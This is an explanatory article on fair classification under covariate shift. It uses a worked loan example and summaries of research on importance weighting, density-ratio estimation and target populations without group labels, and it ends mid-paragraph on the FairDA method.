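# Fair classification under covariate shift with unlabelled or unseen target populations

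## Why a fair classifier can become unfair in a new population

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will probably repay and those who probably won't. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past cases with known outcomes. Fair classification looks for rules that predict well and also treat groups, such as men and women, alike by some stated statistical measure. Standard methods check that measure on data from the same population as the past cases. If the classifier is then used on a different population, it may no longer be fair by that measure, even though the rule hasn't changed.

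Fair classification under covariate shift deals with one version of this problem, in which the mix of people changes but people with the same characteristics behave as before. For example, loan applicants in a new region might have less in savings, but an applicant with a given amount of savings is as likely to repay there as anywhere else. A developer's options depend a good deal on whether any data from the new region exist.

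### Three measures of fairness

The source population supplies the labelled training data, and the target population is the one on which the developer will use the classifier. Each person has features $X$ (such as savings, income or an X-ray image), a group attribute $A$ (such as sex or race), and a label $Y$, the outcome that the classifier predicts. Here $A$ is 0 or 1, and $Y=1$ is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The classifier's decision is $\hat{Y}$, with $\hat{Y}=1$ for a positive decision, such as granting the loan.

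Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions in the two groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people with the good outcome only. The share of them who get a positive decision is the true positive rate, and it has to be the same in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

Equalised odds adds the matching condition for people with the bad outcome, whose rate of positive decisions is the false positive rate:

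$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers usually report the difference between the two sides, called the gap, and require it to be below some small number.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was a poor standard. A lender can meet demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen unintentionally if the training data contain few people from the second group. Demographic parity also rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, while equalised odds always allows it. Demographic parity is still used despite these criticisms,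 partly because it has roots in anti-discrimination law, as Asiaee and Aryan (2026) note in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*.

All three measures are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of $\hat{Y}$, $A$ and $Y$, not on how the classifier works inside. This matters more under covariate shift than it did in their work, because the joint distribution can change with the population. A fairness gap is therefore a property of a classifier on a particular population, and strictly speaking, no classifier is fair by itself.

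### Covariate shift

The joint distribution of features, group and label always splits into two factors: how common each kind of person is, and how likely the good outcome is for a person of that kind. Covariate shift is the case where the first factor changes between source and target and the second does not:

$$P_{\text{source}}(x,a,y) = P_{\text{source}}(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a),$$
$$P_{\text{target}}(x,a,y) = P_{\text{target}}(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a).$$

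*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this form. Its example is two areas, one with a smaller share of women among its loan applicants than the other. An applicant with given features and sex, however, is equally likely to repay in both areas.

When label frequency changes, the proportion of good outcomes within a group, $P(Y \mid A)$, changes while the distribution of features among people with a given outcome, $P(X \mid Y,A)$, stays the same. When $P(Y \mid X,A)$ changes, which is often called concept shift, two applicants with the same recorded features and group have different chances of repaying depending on which population they come from. This division into three kinds comes from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which brought the competing names then in use into one scheme. *Challenges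 in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives a version without a group attribute, in which covariate shift means that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed.

A developer who ignores the group can mistake a change in the mix of groups for a change in behaviour. Suppose that low savers in group 0 repay with probability 0.1 and low savers in group 1 with probability 0.3. If the two groups are equally common among low savers, the overall probability that a low saver repays is 0.2. If group 1's share rises to three quarters, that probability rises to 0.25. So $P(Y \mid X)$ changes even though $P(Y \mid X,A)$ does not.

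The term "covariate shift" is also used more loosely. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) applies it to any change in how features arise from their causes, and reserves "exclusive covariate shift" for cases where nothing else changes. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines it as a change in $P(X)$, without requiring anything else to stay fixed. A method designed for covariate shift in the strict sense can fail on a shift that meets only a looser definition.

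The kinds of shift are harder to tell apart in a real case than in the formulas. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift in lending, and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. But rising wages are covariate shift only if people with a given income are as likely to repay as before. If prices rise along with wages, the same dollar income buys less and probably goes with a different chance of repaying, which is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

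Lending routinely produces differences between source and target populations. Lenders know repayment outcomes only for people to whom they lent, so, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out, they often train credit models on accepted applicants and then apply them to everyone who applies. This is covariate shift if past acceptances depended only on recorded features and group, because accepted applicants then repay at the same rate as all applicants with the same features and group. If loan officers also relied on impressions they didn't record, the two rates differ and the shift is not covariate shift.

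A lending rule can also change the population it is later applied to. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models borrowers whose credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default, while the chance of repaying at a given score and in a given group stays fixed. Earlier lending decisions therefore change the spread of scores among the next round of applicants. In this model, a rule that offered the best available compromise between the lender's losses and fairness on the old data can be worse than a fairer rule that causes the lender no greater losses when each rule is applied to the population it has produced.

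### A loan rule that stops being fair

In a simple example, a lender serves two groups of equal size. The only feature is savings, high or low. High savers repay with probability 0.8 and low savers with probability 0.2, in both groups and in both the source and target populations. In the source population, half of each group are high savers. The lender accepts high savers and rejects low savers.

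In the source population, the rule satisfies all three measures. Half of each group gets a loan. In each group, a fraction $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ are high savers who would repay and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ are low savers who would repay, so the true positive rate is $0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 0.8$ in both groups. The false positive rate, calculated the same way from people who would default, is $0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$ in both.

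In the target, group 0 is as before, but only 20% of group 1 are high savers. Now $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ of group 1 are high savers who would repay, and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ are low savers who would repay. The true positive rate in group 1 falls to

$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.16} = 0.5,$$

while in group 0 it is still 0.8. The acceptance rates are 0.5 and 0.2, a gap of 0.3. Equalised odds fails on its second condition too, since the false positive rate in group 1 drops to $0.04/(0.04+0.64)$, or about 0.06.

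| | Group 0, source and target | Group 1, source | Group 1, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high savers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share who would repay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each person's chance of repaying is the same in the source and the target, and so is the rule's decision about them. In both populations, the rule denies loans to low savers in group 1 who would repay, but the target has more such people. Out of every 1,000 members of group 1 in the target, 320 would repay, and the rule turns away 160 of them because their savings are low.

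If a share $h$ of a group are high savers, its true positive rate under this rule is $4h/(1+3h)$, which rises with $h$. The two groups' rates can therefore match only if the groups have the same share of high savers. If both groups had fallen to 20% high savers, both would have a true positive rate of 0.5, and the rule would still satisfy equal opportunity even though it would reject half of the people who would repay. If group 1 shrank to a tenth of all applicants but kept the same share of high savers, none of the measures would change, because each is calculated within a group. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) lists changed group proportions among the reasons why an unbiased credit model can become unfair. That can happen when the lender retrains the model every year, as in that work, because a different mix of training cases gives a different model, but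 it can't happen to a fixed rule under these three measures.

Whether the rule has become unfair depends on the fairness criterion. In the target, it still gives loans to exactly the people with a good chance of repaying, and 80% of those who get one repay, whichever group they belong to. It therefore satisfies predictive parity, a recognised fairness criterion. But it violates equal opportunity, because someone who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in group 0 and only a 50% chance in group 1. We can't tell from these rates which criterion is right, but a developer who has promised equal opportunity will break that promise in the target without changing anything.

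Accuracy, in the last row of the table, is 80% in every column, so a lender who monitored only accuracy, even separately for each group, would see nothing wrong.

### How often this happens in real data

Rezaei and colleagues demonstrate this most directly. They took a standard German credit data set, drew source and target samples that differed to varying degrees, and applied two methods that equalise true positive rates between men and women on the source but make no allowance for shift. On the target, the gap between the sexes tended to grow as the shift became stronger.

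In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to study shifts that occur naturally rather than ones constructed by researchers. One of their tasks is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model on one state, adjusted its acceptance thresholds until it met demographic parity by race there, and tested it on the 49 others. Accuracy and parity both varied widely between states, and a model that met parity in its training state could violate it in another. Changes over time had much less effect. A model trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, but its demographic parity gap hardly changed, and the same was true of models with a fairness correction.

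Ding and colleagues leave open why fairness was steadier across years than across states. One possible explanation, suggested by the loan example, is that the features of different racial groups changed in similar ways over the four years, whereas between two states the features can differ for one group but not another. Their data could be used to test this.

Medical imaging provides a real example similar to the constant accuracy in the table. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from other institutions. Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but models that were fair in Boston, with similar error rates across groups, were often not fair elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a group attribute, the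 correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and positive but weak in three. The correlations ranged from −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung, with fairness measured across combinations of sex and race, to 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured across age groups.

None of this shows that covariate shift in the strict sense caused the unfairness. Schrouff and colleagues tested for the cause directly in a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from two US states, where its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points. The mix of patients had changed, since the Colombian patients were somewhat older (median age 44 against 40). But some conditions were also more or less common among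 patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex, so every part of the distribution had changed. Covariate shift is thus an assumption that makes the problem tractable, and a developer needs some reason to believe it holds in a given case.

### What the developer knows about the target

Developers still need to assume something about how the target differs from the source. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) points out that if there is no limit on how the target may differ from the source, no method can find the most accurate fair classifier for the target from source data. Fairness on the source doesn't guarantee fairness on the target, as the loan rule shows. A developer's options depend on the assumption and on the available data, which come in four main forms.

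Suppose that the lender is about to expand into a new region. In the easiest case, it already holds applications from there, with savings and group recorded. Rezaei and colleagues work in this setting, where they have features, groups and labels from the source but only features and groups from the target. Researchers often call such a target "known", although its outcomes are unknown. With enough applications, the lender can work out how common each kind of applicant is relative to the source, a quantity called the density ratio. It will see that only a fifth of group 1 are high savers and that its rule would accept 30 percentage points fewer of them. But however many applications arrive, they can't show who repays, because nobody in the new region has yet repaid or defaulted. The lender will find out whether accepted applicants repay only years later, and it will never find out whether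 rejected applicants would have repaid.

The applications may also lack the group attribute, because the lender did not ask for it or was not allowed to. The lender then sees only that 35% of all applicants in the new region are high savers, down from 50%. If the two groups are still equal in size, this is consistent with the example, where 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 are high savers. It is equally consistent with 35% in both groups, which would leave the rule as fair as before, or with 20% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, which would reverse the gap.

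A lender with no applications from the region may still be able to say how different the region could plausibly be. If it is confident that between 20% and 50% of each group are high savers, then each group's true positive rate lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the gap between groups can't exceed 0.3. Researchers call such a collection of possible targets an ambiguity set, and any guarantee based on it covers only the targets it contains. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses an ambiguity set to audit a given classifier, searching all distributions within a chosen distance of the source for the one on which the classifier does worst by a measure of group fairness.

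Finally, the lender may have labelled data from several regions where it already operates, but none from the new one. *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) studies this situation, with each training case marked by the population it came from. Its motivating example is medicine. Most of the US patient data used to train medical models come from California, Massachusetts and New York, with almost none from the other 47 states, so the models will often be used on patients from places that contributed no data. With data from several populations, a developer can at least observe what varies between them and what doesn't.

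Domain adaptation means training a model for one particular target population only, with the help of data from that population, usually unlabelled. Domain generalisation means training on several source populations so that the model works on one never seen. Methods that use a single source and a stated range of targets fit neither term well. The terms are also used inconsistently. Singh and colleagues call their approach domain adaptation, and Pham and colleagues classify it that way, although it can do without any data from the target and relies instead on a causal diagram of what might change. It is therefore safer to check which data a method needs than to rely on what it is called.

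When no data from the target population are available, methods have to rely on assumptions. According to *Rural Readiness* (2026), such methods usually restrict how far the target may lie from the sources, though the one the paper proposes does not. One common restriction requires the target to be a mixture of the sources. A lender whose existing regions have 30% and 50% high savers in group 1 could assume this for a region with 40%, but not for the region in the example, whose 20% lies outside that range.

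## What unlabelled target data reveal about fairness

A lender that already holds applications from a new region can calculate its rule's error rate and true positive rates there before anyone has repaid a loan. This works only if the applications record savings and group, people with the same features and group are as likely to repay in the target as in the source, and every kind of applicant in the target also occurs in the source.

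### From source outcomes to target rates

The source data contain outcomes, so the lender can estimate from them how likely each kind of applicant is to repay, $r(x,a)=P(Y=1 \mid x,a)$. Under covariate shift the same probabilities apply in the target. The target applications supply the other ingredient, which is how common each kind of applicant is there. If the rule accepts an applicant of kind $(x,a)$ with probability $c(x,a)$, the true positive rate of group $a$ in the target is

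$$\text{TPR}_a = \frac{\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x \mid a)\, r(x,a)\, c(x,a)}{\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x \mid a)\, r(x,a)}.$$

The denominator is the share of the group who would repay, and the numerator is the share who would repay and also get a loan. In group 1 of the loan example these are 0.32 and 0.16, so the true positive rate is 0.5. Replacing $r$ by $1-r$ gives the false positive rate. The error rate is the share of applicants whom the rule accepts and who would default, plus the share whom it rejects and who would repay, and none of these calculations uses target labels.

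Importance weighting arrives at the same numbers without a model of repayment. For any quantity $f(X,A,Y)$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[f] &= \sum_{x,a,y} P_{\text{target}}(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a)\,f(x,a,y)\\
&= \sum_{x,a,y} P_{\text{source}}(x,a)\,P(y \mid x,a)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x,a)}{P_{\text{source}}(x,a)}\,f(x,a,y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X,A)\,f].
\end{aligned}$$

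The first line uses covariate shift. The second multiplies and divides by $P_{\text{source}}(x,a)$, which makes sense only if that probability is positive wherever the target has applicants. The factor $w$ is the density ratio. To estimate a true positive rate, the lender takes its labelled source cases and counts each one $w_i$ times:

$$\widehat{\text{TPR}}_a = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w_i\,\hat{y}_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w_i\,y_i}.$$

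When every weight equals 1, this is the ordinary estimator for a single population. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) starts from that estimator and then adds unlabelled cases.

In the loan example, high savers in group 1 make up 25% of all source applicants and 10% of target applicants, so their weight is 0.4. Low savers in group 1 rise from 25% to 40%, so their weight is 1.6. Among 1,000 source members of group 1, 400 are high savers who repaid and 100 are low savers who repaid. After weighting, both counts become 160. The rule accepts only the high savers, so the estimate is 160/320, or 0.5 again.

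Ulichney and Coston (2026) prove in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that both routes give the expected loss of any fixed predictor in the target population. Expected loss is an average and a true positive rate is a ratio of two averages, so the result also applies to fairness.

### When a premise fails

Suppose that low savers in group 1 repay with probability 0.05 in the new region, not 0.2. The true positive rate of group 1 is then $0.16/(0.16+0.04)=0.8$, the same as in group 0, so there is no gap to repair. If they repay with probability 0.4, the rate is 0.33 and the gap is wider than the lender thinks. The applications look identical in all three cases, so the lender would compute 0.5 in each. As Ulichney and Coston note, the assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable can't be tested directly with the observed data.

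The same unlabelled target data can lead to very different estimates if covariate shift is replaced by another assumption. In their work on shifts in label frequency within each group, Asiaee and Aryan assume that the distribution of features among repayers and among defaulters stays fixed while the proportion of repayers changes. They too estimate what they need from unlabelled target data. In the source, 80% of group 1's repayers and 20% of its defaulters are high savers. If only 20% of the whole group are high savers in the target, their assumption implies that nobody in group 1 will repay, whereas covariate shift implies that 32% will.

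Support overlap fails if, for example, the source contains no low savers from group 1. Their repayment probability could then be anything between 0 and 1, so the true positive rate in the target could be anything between $0.16/0.96$, about 0.17, and 1. The weighted estimator returns exactly 1 without indicating this uncertainty, because it uses only high savers, all of whom the rule accepts. Checking the average weight detects the problem here. Weights should average 1 over the source cases in a group whose overall share is unchanged, but these average 0.2.

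Lenders run into this failure easily. A lender that has always followed the rule in the example has no repayment data on low savers, however many applied. Ulichney and Coston therefore require that every kind of source applicant had some chance of getting a loan, and that loan decisions depended only on recorded features. They then divide each labelled case's weight by that chance. If the lender had once accepted a random quarter of low savers, each low saver in group 1 with a known outcome would count $1.6/0.25 = 6.4$ times.

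If the target data don't include the group attribute, the lender knows only the overall share of high savers, 35%. Even if it knows that the groups are equal in size, the share in group 1 could be anything from 0 to 70%, so the difference between the groups' true positive rates could be as large as 0.90 in either direction.

### Repairing the loan rule

A developer needs to know the target error and the target fairness gap to find the most accurate fair rule for the target. Singh and colleagues treat the lack of these two quantities as the central problem. When the three premises hold, the lender has both and can correct its rule.

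One repair is to accept group 1's low savers with probability 0.6. That adds $0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.096$ to the numerator of the group's true positive rate, which becomes $0.256/0.32 = 0.8$, equal to group 0's. But accuracy in group 1 falls from 0.80 to $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.44 = 0.512$, because accuracy among its low savers drops to $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.44$ while accuracy among its high savers stays at 0.8. About 62% of the loans to group 1 would end in default. The group's false positive rate also rises to 0.62, against 0.2 in group 0, so the classifier is further from equalised odds than before.

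The lender could also bring group 0 down to 0.5 by accepting its high savers with probability 0.625. Accuracy in group 0 falls to about 0.69, and accuracy over both groups is 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the first repair. Both repairs satisfy equal opportunity, so an algorithm that minimises target error under that constraint would choose this one, even though it helps nobody in group 1 and refuses loans to people in group 0 who would have repaid.

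Both repairs treat people with the same savings differently by group. If the lender can't do that, for instance for legal reasons, its decisions can depend only on savings. True positive rates in this target are then equal only if the lender accepts high and low savers at the same rate, which means ignoring savings.

### Why demographic parity needs no labels

The lender can measure demographic parity in the target by running its rule on the applications and counting acceptances in each group. This requires the group attribute, but not a stable $P(Y \mid X,A)$ or support overlap. In the earlier case where the source had no low savers from group 1, the lender could not determine the true positive rate, but it could still find that the rule accepts 20% of the group.

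Equalised odds also depends on outcomes, which the applications don't contain. The lender has to replace each missing label with a probability learned from the source, so any error in that probability enters the fairness estimate. In Rezaei and colleagues' minimax method, the condition for demographic parity is likewise a simple linear constraint on target predictions, but equal opportunity requires first estimating how many people in each target group have the good outcome.

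*Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) lists existing fairness methods, and the list shows the same pattern. Half of its ten entries for demographic parity need no labels. Among its five entries for equalised odds, only the method of Rezaei and colleagues needs no labels. A lender whose only fairness criterion is demographic parity still needs the source outcomes, and the assumptions about them, to know how much accuracy it loses by enforcing parity.

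### How much precision the weights cost

The weighted estimator is right on average, but it can vary widely from sample to sample because a few source cases with large weights may largely determine the result. The usual measure of this variability is the second moment of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w^2]$, which is 1 when source and target have the same distribution. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted cases give about the same precision as $n/\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w^2]$ unweighted ones.

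For group 1 in the loan example, the second moment of the weights is $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 1.6^2 = 1.36$, so 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 735 unweighted ones. True positive rates can lose more precision. With 200 source cases from group 1, about 20 are low savers who repaid, and these 20 carry half the weight in the denominator. The standard error of the true positive rate is about 0.06 even if the weights are known exactly, whereas the unweighted rate in the source has a standard error of 0.04. Group 0's estimate loses no precision because its weights are all 1. Havaldar and colleagues call a shift that affects only one group asymmetric covariate shift, and expect it to occur when one group is under-represented in the training data. That group then starts with few cases and also loses the most precision.

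Larger shifts are much worse. Take a single feature that follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both populations, with mean 0 in the source and mean $d$ in the target. The density ratio is $w(x)=e^{dx-d^2/2}$, and its second moment is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w^2] = e^{-d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[e^{2dX}] = e^{-d^2}e^{2d^2} = e^{d^2}.$$

| Difference in means $d$ | Second moment | What 10,000 source cases are worth |
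|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | about 180 |
| 3 | about 8,100 | about 1 |

Small shifts in many features add up in the same way. If 20 independent features each move by half a standard deviation, the second moment is $e^{20 \times 0.25} = e^5$, or about 148.

Rezaei and colleagues use this pair of distributions to argue that importance weighting fails even under mild shifts. They require $\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[w]$ to be finite, and mistakenly state that it isn't when two normal distributions have equal variance and slightly different means. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[w]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w^2]$, which is $e^{d^2}$ and finite for every $d$. The largest possible weight is infinite, however, because $w(x)$ grows without limit as $x$ does.

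*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, which Rezaei and colleagues cite for the requirement, treats the two conditions separately and works through this example. If the weights have an upper limit, the gap between weighted source error and true target error shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/2}$ with $m$ training cases. If they have no limit but a finite second moment, the guaranteed rate is $m^{-3/8}$. For two normal distributions, the weights' second moment is infinite only when the source's standard deviation is at most 0.71 times the target's. In an illustration with mixtures of normal distributions, importance weighting learned a good classifier fairly quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. At 0.3 times, its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training cases.

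Rezaei and colleagues could have taken a better example from their own experiments. In two of their three settings, they sampled the source using a normal curve half or a third as wide as the target's, and for normal populations of those widths the second moment really is infinite. Their practical warning still holds, because a second moment of 8,100, though finite, is too large to be useful.

A developer also cannot rely on the observed weights to detect this problem. At $d=3$, the source cases that contribute most to the weights' second moment lie around $x=6$, six standard deviations from the source mean, and a sample of 10,000 will almost never contain one. The observed weights therefore vary much less than the weights in the full source population.

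### Estimating and taming the weights

So far the weights have been exact, but in practice the developer has to estimate them. A common way is to train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. Its odds that a case comes from the target, multiplied by the ratio of the source sample size to the target sample size, estimate the density ratio. Another is to fit the ratio by least squares. The squared error of a candidate $f$ is

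$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[(w-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[f^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[f] + \text{constant},$$

and both expectations on the right are averages that the developer can calculate without knowing $w$. For group 1's high savers, within the group, this means minimising $0.5f^2 - 2 \times 0.2f$, which gives $f=0.4$ as it should.

In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) prove nearly optimal error bounds for estimators of both kinds when the ratio has no upper limit. They also find that weighting can be unnecessary for training. If the ratio never exceeds $B$, a model's mean squared error in the target is at most $B$ times its error in the source, and a similar guarantee holds for unlimited ratios if very large values are rare enough. In their simulations, a model trained on the source without weights sometimes outperformed weighted models,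 even those that used the true ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) studies the same estimation problem but keeps the weighting.

The result of Xu and colleagues addresses only part of the fairness problem. A flexible model can learn $P(Y \mid X,A)$ from unweighted source data, but its true positive rate in the target population still depends on the distribution of covariates there. To estimate that rate, the developer must average over target applications or weight the source data.

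Ulichney and Coston do both at once. When the source has outcomes for everybody, an estimator of the kind they use takes the form

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{target}} \hat{\mu}(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{source}} \hat{w}(x_i)\,\bigl(L_i - \hat{\mu}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $L_i$ is the observed loss and $\hat{\mu}$ is a model of the expected loss. If $\hat{\mu}$ is correct, the second sum averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the second sum cancels the errors of $\hat{\mu}$. On intensive-care records, their estimator, which also corrects for selective outcomes, tracked the true target loss more closely than methods that dealt with covariate shift alone or selective outcomes alone. They tested average loss only, so how well the approach estimates gaps between groups remains open.

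Another remedy is to pull the weights back towards 1, accepting some bias for less noise. In a second paper from the same month, Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, derive how far to go when only the groups' proportions change. Suppose that a minority makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the target. Full weighting trains as if its share were 30%. Their bound on target error is lowest at

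$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{target}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{source}},$$

where the $\pi$ are the minority's shares and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.25$, training would treat the minority as 25% of the population. The value of $\gamma$ is larger when the minority sample is small or the groups resemble each other, and it goes to zero as both samples grow.

A fairness constraint may in effect give an under-represented group more weight, and so appear to improve accuracy over a model trained on the wrong mix of groups. Asiaee and Aryan recommend correcting the mix before measuring how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

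Shrinking the weights is riskier when the purpose is to measure unfairness. If the lender moved group 1's feature weights halfway towards 1, to 0.7 and 1.3, it would estimate a true positive rate of $0.28/0.41$, or 0.68. The gap to group 0 would appear to be 0.12 when it is really 0.3. Shrinking moves the fairness estimate towards its value in the source population, which in this example is perfect fairness.

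The choice of estimator can matter as much. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) built several fairness measures for regression that differed only in how they estimated a density ratio. The measures gave significantly different results, and sometimes differed on which of two algorithms was fairer. The study did not address covariate shift, but a developer who estimates target fairness with weights has good reason to try more than one estimator.

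### Targets without group labels

In the United States, lenders may collect applicants' race and ethnicity for mortgages but not for credit cards, car loans or student loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Without these data, auditors use census data to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group from proxies such as surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such a method in an analysis behind a \$98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

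Kallus and colleagues prove that proxies generally don't determine the gap in either acceptance rates or true positive rates. They instead calculate the narrowest range of gaps consistent with the data. To see how this works for acceptance rates in the loan example, suppose that the new region has two equally large districts. Group 1 makes up 90% of applicants in the first and 10% in the second, and the rule accepts 23% and 47% of applicants there. In the first district, accepted members of group 1 make up between 13% and 23% of applicants, because only 10% of applicants belong to group 0. In the second, they make up between 0 and 10%. Across both districts, group 1's acceptance rate therefore lies between 0.13 and 0.33, group 0's lies between 0.37 and 0.57, and the gap is between 0.04 and 0.44. This range contains the true gap of 0.3. Because the whole range is above zero, the lender can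 be sure that group 1 is worse off, which it couldn't tell without the districts.

Kallus and colleagues require only that the probability of each group given the proxy be the same in the census data as among the applicants. The distribution of the proxy may differ. This is covariate shift again, with group membership in place of the label.

In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) train classifiers in this situation rather than only measuring fairness. They use a form of demographic parity that compares the groups' average scores, and propose one method for when the group attribute is available only in the source data and another for when it is available only in the target data.

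Prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS) is for a lender that has group labels only in the source data. It estimates density ratios $w_{\text{CS}}(x)$ from the features, then finds the closest non-negative weights $w_i$ by minimising $\sum_i |w_i - w_{\text{CS}}(x_i)|$ under two constraints. The weighted share of good outcomes may differ by at most $\delta$ between any two groups, and each group must keep its total weight. Because the groups have similar success rates after reweighting, a classifier trained on the reweighted data tends to give them similar scores.

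Because the density ratios depend on features alone, PCCS can't detect that one group has changed more than another. In the loan example, high savers fall from 50% to 35% of all applicants, so PCCS would weight them by 0.7 and other applicants by 1.3 in both groups. The weighted share of repayers would then be 0.41 in each group, which satisfies the constraint for any $\delta$, so PCCS would make no further changes. In the real target the shares are 0.5 and 0.32, and the acceptance gap of 0.3 would remain.

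Target-fair covariate shift (TFCS) handles the opposite case, where only the target has group labels. It measures the differences in average score between groups on the target and adds their squares, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, to the weighted classification loss on the source. The algorithm trains a classifier, calculates how a small change in each source case's weight would change this total, adjusts the weights and trains again. It can therefore measure the gap in the loan example. But the source has no group labels and the score uses only features, so with savings as the only feature, TFCS could reach parity only by giving everyone the same score.

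Both methods assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable. The earlier example with a changing mix of groups showed that this assumption can fail even when $P(Y \mid X,A)$, which also conditions on the group, is stable.

Coston and colleagues tested the methods on two problems. The first was predicting whether Americans would have high annual healthcare costs. People earning under \$21,000 were the source, everyone else was the target, and groups were defined by race and sex. The second was predicting repayment of mobile-phone loans in one East African country after training in another, with groups defined by age and sex. The table gives the largest difference between any two groups in the share scoring above the decision threshold, in percentage points. It also gives the AUC, the probability that a random person with the positive label scores higher than a random person without it.

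| Training | Health costs: largest gap | Health costs: AUC | Mobile loans: largest gap | Mobile loans: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the target itself | 27.7 | 0.800 | 14.5 | 0.658 |
| On the source, no adjustment | 30.2 | 0.799 | 8.1 | 0.642 |
| Covariate shift weights only | 21.1 | 0.786 | 7.2 | 0.639 |
| Fairness weights only | 18.5 | 0.799 | 7.7 | 0.640 |
| PCCS | 14.3 | 0.788 | 3.3 | 0.630 |
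| TFCS | 3.4 | 0.708 | 4.4 | 0.639 |

PCCS reduced the gap in both problems with little loss of AUC, despite its blind spot. With $\lambda$ set to 100, TFCS nearly closed the gap for health costs but clearly lowered AUC. For the loans, raising $\lambda$ above 0.01 didn't improve parity. Shift doesn't always widen the gap, since the loan model trained in the other country had a smaller gap than the one trained on the target. None of these results concern true positive rates, which neither method tries to equalise.

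*Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reverses the usual problem by considering a target with outcomes but no group labels, and a source with group labels. Its method, FairDA, has two adversarial stages, each of which trains two networks against each other. In the first, one network learns to predict group membership from source features, while an opponent is trained to distinguish source from target using the features' internal representation. Training pushes the representation towards one in which the opponent can't distinguish them, in the hope that the group predictor will then also work on the target. In the second, a classifier learns to predict the outcome from target data, while another opponent is trained to recover the predicted group from the classifier's representation.

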